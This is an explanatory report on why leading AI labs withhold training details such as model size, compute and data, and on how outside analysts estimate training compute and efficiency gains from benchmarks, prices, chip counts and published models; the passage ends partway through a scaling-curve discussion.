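# Secrecy about AI training methods and how outsiders estimate hidden efficiency gains

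## What is hidden, and what outsiders can measure

Leading AI companies sell access to their models but mostly keep secret how they built them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not publish the size of their newest models, the amount of computing used to train them, or most of the improvements in method behind them. These are *closed models*, which means the developer does not publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the design. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and count them. The secrecy is only a few years old and is usually dated to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how it was built.

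Outside analysts try to recover the missing facts, and they often most want to know about improvements in training methods. If two companies have the same number of chips but one needs only a third as much computing to train an equally good model, that company is ahead, and counting chips will not reveal its lead. Analysts have to work from what they can observe, such as test scores, prices, response speed and occasional leaks.

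### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published many details about it. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a price of $10 per million *tokens* (units of text, often a word or part of one) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, adds that the model can handle 1,050,000 tokens at once and write up to 128,000, and that its knowledge ends on 30 April 2026.

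Disclosure about training data is much less precise. European Union law requires a summary on a standard form, which has three size bands for text. OpenAI ticked the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens", in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and that band covers both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest by type: web pages that its own crawler collected, material from partners, user data, and synthetic text from earlier models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

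Some details of the hardware are public. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type. Its headline gives the figure as 100,000 GPUs, but the body of the article says 100,000 "server racks". Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would mean 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which supports the headline.

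OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers data and training in three short paragraphs. They describe the filtering of personal information and, in general terms, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. They do not give the model's size, architecture or amount of computing used. Anthropic is no more forthcoming about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

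### Size and training compute

*Parameters* are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the model's size. In the simplest design, a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts model* instead contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as *total parameters*, which are all those it stores, or *active parameters*, which are those it uses for one token. The example from here on is an invented model with 1 trillion total parameters and 100 billion active ones. It needs enough memory to store all 1 trillion, but does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 100 billion.

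*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, in units called FLOP. For language models a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group's database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Text used twice in training counts twice. If the invented model trains on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using total instead of active parameters would make this figure ten times too high.

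For Astra, neither number on the right-hand side is public. The token figure is at least 10 trillion, but that lower bound describes the amount of data collected rather than the number of tokens the model processed. Reinforcement learning makes the number processed harder to estimate, because the model writes much of the text it learns from, and a count of collected documents omits that text.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute without knowing the number of parameters or tokens. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak achieved in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. Epoch AI did this for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30 percent utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹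 FLOP.

Outsiders don't know how long Astra's training run lasted. Suppose, in round numbers, that it used 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieved 40 percent of that peak. The cluster would then perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a 30-day run would come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 90-day run to about 6 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's data summary gives 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, as the latest date of data collection, so some training probably continued into August, but the start date is unknown.

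### Efficiency gain and effective compute

Two developers can use the same amount of training compute and end up with models of very different quality, because one has better methods. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter describes the usual way to measure this difference. On a graph of capability against training compute, models built by one method lie along a rising line, and a better method moves the line to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The *efficiency gain* is the factor by which the compute shrinks. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that factor. With a gain of 4, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the older method would have needed that much to reach the same result.

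The size of an efficiency gain always depends on the reference method it is measured against. A method includes the network design, the training procedure, and the choice and cleaning of the data, which may well matter more than the other two. A developer that will not describe its data is therefore also withholding information about part of its efficiency.

The gain can also change with the size of the run. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. An efficiency gain measured on small models may therefore be far off for large ones.

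*Distillation*, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes efficiency gains hard to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. A developer starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using about 103 percent of BERT's compute, and would have saved nothing on training. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so a developer with a strong unreleased model to distill can look very efficient. Astra's use of synthetic data from three earlier GPT models raises a similar accounting problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is distillation in the strict sense, because they do not know the models'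 relative sizes.

### Three unknowns

A model's size, the compute used to train it, and the efficiency of its training method are separate quantities, though discussions of closed models tend to conflate them. A larger model doesn't necessarily take more compute to train. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes the same compute as one with 100 billion and 20 trillion. Nor does more compute necessarily mean a better method, and a model may be better because of either its compute or its method.

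Nobody outside can observe the efficiency gain directly. An analyst has to work out how much compute the reference method would need to match the closed model's test scores, and then divide by the compute the developer really spent. If that second figure comes from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, every error in the size carries over into the gain. Say that models with published training details imply that the invented model's scores would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the reference method. The answer then depends on what the analyst believes about size and data:

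| Assumed active parameters | Assumed training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 50 billion | 20 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 200 billion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 |

If an analyst guesses that a model is half its true size, the estimated efficiency gain is twice the true gain. If the analyst also guesses half the true token count, the estimate is four times too high, and a developer with nearly ordinary methods appears to have a fivefold advantage. All four rows in the table are consistent with the same test scores.

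An estimate from chips and running time avoids the error in size but has its own errors. Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database into three grades of confidence, with 90 percent ranges of 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold in either direction. GPT-4, for which it had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training, is in the grade with the widest range. Even the middle range is too wide to settle much about efficiency. For the first row of the table, it puts the implied gain anywhere between 0.5 and 50, and the low end would mean the method is worse than the reference.

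When neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores, by checking how much compute other models needed to reach similar scores. This can give a usable rough estimate of compute, but it can't be used to measure efficiency gains, because it assumes the closed model is about as efficient as the models it is compared with. The calculated gain is therefore close to 1, meaning no gain, whatever the developer did. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how scores relate to compute.

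### Training efficiency and serving efficiency

So far "efficiency" has meant the cost of making a model. Running the model to answer users, called serving, has a separate cost. Generating a token uses the same forward step as training and takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the invented model needs about 200 billion operations per token. A developer can lower the cost per token with fewer active parameters, better chips, better software or a larger *batch size*, the number of requests a server generates tokens for at the same time.

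Serving a model can become cheaper without any progress in training. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes as much training compute as one with 100 billion trained on 20 trillion, but needs half the arithmetic per token to run. If the two perform about equally well, customers see a faster and cheaper model with no gain in training efficiency. Training can also become more efficient without changing price or speed, if the developer uses the improvement to build a better model of the same size instead of a smaller, cheaper-to-serve model of the same quality.

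A company can offer a faster version of a model without retraining it. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra with up to twice the speed at twice the price. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, also at twice the standard price. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 is up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1 in ordinary use, at a lower price. That improvement could come from a smaller model or just as easily from better serving software.

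A drop in a model's cost may not reveal what caused it. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token had fallen by only a fifth, to $8 and $40. If OpenAI calculated the cost at list prices, and the mix of input and output tokens was similar, the new model must have used less than about 42 percent as many tokens as the old one. OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models get better results with fewer output tokens. Most of the saving therefore probably came from using fewer tokens. OpenAI may have achieved that through better training, but it doesn't say how much compute the training took.

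Companies also set prices in response to competitors. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both launched at $10 and $50. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices eight days later. One company was probably matching the other, though both companies' costs could have fallen at the same time.

Each kind of evidence tells analysts about some of the unknowns, but other factors can also affect it. The table below introduces one more kind, the *knowledge probe*, which is a set of questions about obscure facts that analysts use to estimate how many parameters a model has.

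| Evidence | What it bears on | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Effective compute (training compute and efficiency gain together) | Training aimed at the tests; distillation |
| Price per token | Active parameters | Profit margin, competitors' prices, serving efficiency |
| Generation speed | Active parameters | Batch size, chips, paid fast modes |
| Knowledge probes | Total parameters | Choice of training data |
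| Chip counts and length of run | Training compute | Utilization, number format |
| Official data summaries | Training tokens, and through them training compute | Very wide bands, repeated data |
| Leaks, insider remarks, hiring, lawsuits | Any of the three, including the methods themselves | Reliability and age of the source |

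## How leading labs stopped publishing training details

In May 2020 OpenAI published details of how it had built its best language model, GPT-3. A table in the paper introducing it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the model's size (175 billion parameters), number of layers (96), layer width, learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and batch size (3.2 million tokens per update). The table also covers seven smaller versions, and each of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens.

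A second table breaks down the training data by source. Filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60 percent of the mix, and the rest came from another collection of web pages, two sets of books and Wikipedia. OpenAI gave the size of each source and the number of passes the model made over it, from less than half a pass over Common Crawl to 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. It described how filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It also reported that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and said that retraining the model would have cost too much.

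The GPT-3 paper identifies its two sets of books only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI kept the weights and sold access to the model online. Secrecy about methods began around 2023, though people sometimes date it to about 2020, partly because of these omissions. The earlier date is fair for weights. The GPT-3 paper still gave enough detail for readers to estimate the training compute. The approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on skills that appear only in larger models, lists 3.14 × 10²³.

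### Still open in 2022

In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, published a large efficiency gain that anyone could use. A developer with more compute can use it for a larger model or more text. Earlier research had found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. After more than 400 training runs, DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both exponents should be close to 0.5. With 100 times the compute, a developer following the older rule would train a model about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Under the newer rule, both would grow about tenfold.

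DeepMind tested its rule for matching training text to model size by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which was four times the size and was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and it took less compute to run. DeepMind published the layer sizes, optimizer, learning rate and type of chip, along with a table of how much text to use for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. A competitor could adopt the rule without repeating any of the 400 training runs behind it.

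Google was also still disclosing the basic numbers. Its PaLM model, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* has a table of parameters, tokens and training compute for GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and other leading models. Outsiders could not fill in the same table for the leading closed models of 2026.

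### GPT-4 and the system cards

OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023 by leaving most training details out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It described GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then adjusted by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers based on people's judgments. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", the company gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method.

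One graph in the report relates directly to efficiency. OpenAI had trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, some with a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to the results. Here L is the model's error at predicting text, C is training compute, and c is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI measured the error on its own internal code. The graph is good evidence that OpenAI could forecast its own results, but outsiders can't use it to compare the company's method with anyone else's.

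*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, then tries to estimate the model's size and training data from the graph. An ordinary dense model would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, 20 times the largest training set anyone had reported. That seemed implausible, so the paper instead assumes a mixture-of-experts design with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

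The table below sets the two older papers beside the GPT-4 report and the disclosures for two models from 2026.

| Document | Size | Training compute | Data | Architecture | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (2020) | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 300 billion tokens; five sources with shares | Layers, widths and changes from GPT-2 | Learning rate, tokens per update |
| Chinchilla paper (2022) | 70 billion | About 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 trillion tokens; named dataset with shares | Layers and widths | Optimizer, learning rate, tokens per update, rule for choosing size |
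| GPT-4 report (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | "Public" and "licensed" | "Transformer-style" | Names of two stages |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | Types of source | Withheld | General description |
| GPT-6 Astra system card and EU data summary (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | More than 10 trillion tokens; types of source | Withheld | General description |

The later documents are much longer than the older papers, but they mostly cover how the model behaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is more than 300 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than one page. That section lists web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as data sources, names the company's web crawler, and describes filtering in general terms. The card does confirm that the two models share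 weights and differ in their safeguards, so analysts need to estimate only one model size.

In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI similarly credits years of research and "big bets" in pre-training (the first stage, on large amounts of text), reinforcement learning and alignment, without explaining what any of the bets were. The post gives scores on about 40 tests, which buyers can use to compare products, but each score combines the effects of method and compute.

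### How a forecast from 2022 held up

A 2022 study of publication decisions for nine models similar to GPT-3 found that developers usually withheld the weights and often the code, but almost always published the architecture and training settings. The study attributed this openness to hiring, because researchers want credit for work that others can check and the best ones are reluctant to join a lab that hides its methods. It nevertheless expected commercial pressure to outweigh this incentive, and gave a 70 percent chance that the three leading developers would become more closed on average in each following year. Developers did become more closed, and the GPT-4 report, published within months, withheld such details. But nobody has measured openness consistently enough to check the forecast for every year.

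The study also gave a 65 percent chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. That was correct, as Google has kept its flagship Gemini models closed. The third forecast gave a 70 percent chance that, for five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and choose to spread its capabilities. That forecast has about a year left to run and looks correct so far. In 2022 the likely candidate was Meta, but Chinese companies have since become at least as important.

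The study underrated how suddenly labs could stop publishing training settings. It also estimated that knowing those settings would save someone replicating GPT-3 about 8 percent of the compute, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 20 percent. That saving is useful but small. A finding like Chinchilla's is worth far more to a competitor because it changes how a developer allocates the whole compute budget.

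### New rules for researchers

For about a decade, technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the same research commercially valuable. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, a Semafor news article, that by early 2024 the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. The chief executive of a major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy," Albergotti wrote, when asked whether the company would publish its discoveries.

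Anthropic told Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. That line is hard to draw in practice, but it explains why a company can publish a great deal and still reveal little about efficiency. Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who helped set up an index of AI companies' transparency, said in the same article that large technology companies were still producing many papers but were less likely to explain how their most advanced models worked. The number of papers a company publishes would therefore not show this decline in disclosure.

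Google DeepMind, formed when Google merged its AI labs in 2023, reportedly went further. In April 2025 the Financial Times described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the Transformer, which Google published in 2017 and which became the basis of OpenAI's GPT models. The account comes from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven is a reasonable number of sources for a newspaper story, though people unhappy with a policy are more likely to talk about it.

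Selective publication may be a bigger problem for outside analysts than an embargo, which only delays papers. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, anyone estimating the state of the art from published papers is using results that are at least six months old and that favor the company publishing them.

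### The transparency index

The fullest attempt to measure disclosure is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The average score was 37 in the first edition in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Anthropic's fell by 5 and Google's by 6.

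These averages are weaker evidence than they look. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and much of that year's rise came from facts the companies released for those reports. In 2025 only 7 companies submitted reports, down from 14, and the researchers compiled the other 6 themselves. They also replaced or changed 91 of the 100 items and made several stricter. Because of these changes, a company could have lost points without withholding anything new.

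Some of the decline in disclosure was real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but did not disclose the figure in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. The leading labs also scored so low on training that the exact scoring rules hardly matter. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three of the 34 items about how a company built its model. The table gives the percentage of points that selected developers earned in four areas.

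| Developer and model | Data sources | Data size and makeup | Compute | Model size, design and origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 20 | 44 | 75 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

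Some of the nine items in the compute column are easy to satisfy, such as naming whoever supplied the computing, which nine companies did. Wan and colleagues also compared the scores with Epoch AI's estimates and found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the companies that disclosed the least about it. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the energy used in the final training run, which is another item in the column. Outsiders could also use energy figures to estimate training compute, since the power draw of the common chips is public.

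### Who still publishes

IBM got every point for training, and its disclosures are unusually detailed. It says its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing and only $2 million on the final pre-training run. But Granite 3 8B is a small model, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than small benchmark gains. Its openness is therefore weak evidence that a company competing for the lead could disclose as much without falling behind.

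Chinese open-weight developers, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish information that is more useful to outside analysts. For their models in the 2025 index, both companies released the weights and disclosed the architecture and the amount of training data. DeepSeek also disclosed the type and amount of hardware, the length of the final run and how it divided compute between teams. Analysts can calculate training compute from these details, so they can use models like these as a reference when estimating the efficiency of closed ones.

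Their openness has limits. Neither scores above 20 percent on data sources or data makeup, and of the 13 companies only IBM released the code needed to train its model. An analyst can learn how much text DeepSeek used without learning what was in it or how the company cleaned it.

Their reasons for publishing are less clear. A developer that is behind has less to lose from revealing its methods, and a free model with a credible paper attracts users, researchers and prestige that an unknown closed product would not. If that is the main reason, the openness could end once one of these companies takes the lead. Meta's record suggests that such openness may not last. In early 2024 Albergotti called it the lone outlier among the big companies for sharing its research. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, though it was still releasing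 weights.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Labs have a strong commercial reason to keep their training methods secret. DeepMind paid for more than 400 training runs to find the Chinchilla rule, which its competitors then got for free. When leading labs can all buy similar chips, a better method may be one of the few advantages that competitors cannot quickly buy.

Critics answer that the field depends on sharing. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest AI companies are building on work from Google or universities, and that the new secrecy had already held back academic research. This is probably true, but it doesn't give any one company a reason to publish while its rivals don't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed public funding for large-scale computing, warning that otherwise a few companies would hold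 many insights that are "hard to publish". Such funding would help universities run their own experiments, but it would leave the companies' existing methods secret.

The safety argument for secrecy is that publishing a method helps less careful developers build dangerous systems. Anthropic has also applied this argument to the help its product gives customers. Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers, programs that screen requests, designed to block help with frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines or designing AI chips. Other classifiers detect attempts at distillation. Anthropic says it worries that such help could speed up developers whose models carry similar risks without similar safeguards, but it is uncertain how severe the risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

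Labs have both safety and competitive reasons to withhold training details, so outsiders cannot easily tell which one decides. But the two reasons don't apply equally to every detail. Withholding a detailed recipe for a better training method is defensible on safety grounds, since it could plausibly help a reckless developer. Keeping total training compute secret looks mostly commercial, because a reckless developer could learn almost nothing from that figure about how to build a model, while a competitor could use it to work out how far behind it was.

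Another objection is that secrecy can reduce safety, because outsiders cannot check a company's claims. OpenAI acknowledged a trade-off in 2023, when it said it planned to share more technical details of GPT-4 with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Wan and colleagues report that none of the 13 companies they studied discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it publishes, which makes estimates of effective compute based on those results less certain.

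Security is a weaker reason for hiding methods. The greatest concern is theft of the weights, which companies protect directly. OpenAI encrypts stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them. Anthropic and Google have cited security when declining to answer other items in the index, yet both publicly describe how they guard against theft, which might seem the more sensitive subject. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep training data secret because a detailed list of sources could be used in copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

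### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, number of parameters, training process and training compute. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep it confidential. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data.

OpenAI's summary for Astra contributes little to an estimate of efficiency. The form has no field for parameters, training compute or method. Developers can also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate, which could exclude text that the model generates during reinforcement learning. On whether it had bought licenses for data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and explained that it enters into broad partnerships. Under the most relevant websites crawled, the company lists kinds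 of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but names no specific ones. The summary also covers later releases in the model's lifecycle, so updates may come without new figures.

OpenAI says on the form that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the company did not save compute by continuing from the weights of GPT-5.6. It could still have saved some by training on GPT-5.6's output.

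US state AI laws are mostly about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require them to publish a model's size or training method, and they may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets.

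Both laws set a threshold for training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶. Knowing that a model falls under one of these rules gives a lower bound on its compute, but that bound is of very little use for the largest models. At the chip count and speed assumed in the previous section, Astra would have passed the European threshold in less than two days of training and the Californian one in about two weeks.

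Officials at the AI Office can request a model's size and training compute, and could combine them with test scores to roughly estimate its efficiency gain. The public cannot do this, and perhaps the closest substitute is a statement Anthropic makes under its own safety policy about whether AI has sped up its research. In the Mythos 5 system card, the company reported that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It based this partly on how the model's capability score compared with the trend over time. But capability rises with spending on compute as well as with better methods, and Anthropic does not publish that spending.

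## How fast efficiency improves, estimated from public models and prices

Outsiders can estimate how quickly methods improve across the field, even though they cannot observe how efficient a lab's newest model is. They can use that rate to convert a developer's lead in time into a saving in compute. If the training compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, rivals whose methods are six months behind need about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader to reach the same result, or 3.2 times as much if it falls tenfold a year.

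*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), from OpenAI, gave one of the first estimates. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown hoped that reporting efficiency gains would become "a strong and useful norm". The leading labs instead disclosed less, so analysts now fit curves to published models, retrain old and new methods side by side, or track the price of a fixed level of performance.

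### Fitting curves to published models

To fit a curve, an analyst needs each model's training compute, capability, and release date. The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. These lines usually have only a few points. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter, found some lines that implied gains of 30,000× a year.

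A statistical model can use all the data at once. The best-known example is a 2024 paper by Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports its finding that the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year. The 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This uncertainty compounds, so over ten years the gain would be about 340× at the slow end and about 100 million× at the fast end.

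The 2024 paper also assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the largest training runs also have the best methods, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. If smaller labs compensate with better methods, the error goes the other way. Ho concedes that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

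Another difficulty is that benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the models of 2020 gives nearly everything a perfect score a few years later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common.

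They then related capability to training compute F by

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires groups of models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

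The possible range is wide, from 1× to 50× a year, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. A lower k means that compute accounts for less of the improvement and methods account for more. The estimate for the whole field therefore depends largely on twelve open-weight models from one company. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have better data of this kind from their own small test runs, but they don't publish it.

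Curve fitting can in principle capture gains from secret techniques, because these raise the scores of closed models. But it needs accurate compute figures, and for closed models outsiders have to estimate them. Errors in these estimates bias the measured rate of improvement only if they change from year to year. If analysts underestimate compute by more each year as labs disclose less, the fit will show methods improving faster than they really are.

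It also leaves out much of what happens after pre-training. Labs publish too little about the compute they spend on reinforcement learning for anyone to fit a trend. Across the estimates Ho reviewed, the error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. His own guess, which includes all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He is uneasy about this guess because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, and at 10× a year the newer model's methods would be a million times as efficient. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year. The two models took about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU.

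### Retraining old and new methods

Researchers can avoid guessing about compute by training one model with an innovation and one without it, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same error. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the main innovations in language models between 2012 and 2023, to see whether together they account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper implied.

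At small scale they fall far short. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the researchers measured gains of 1.17× from a newer activation function (the step that makes a network's layers nonlinear), 1.44× from a newer way of encoding word positions, and 1.87× from a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). Different learning rate schedules made less than 5 percent difference. Papers that introduced such innovations tended to report larger gains than later papers that compared several of them.

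The gains also overlapped. Undoing four improvements one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.43×, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. An old part may fit badly into a new design, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was when researchers introduced it. Multiplying the gains from a list of published papers will therefore give too high a total.

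At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested innovations together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, improved efficiency 7.9×. The researchers multiplied this by estimates from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted the same kind of curve that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

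L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

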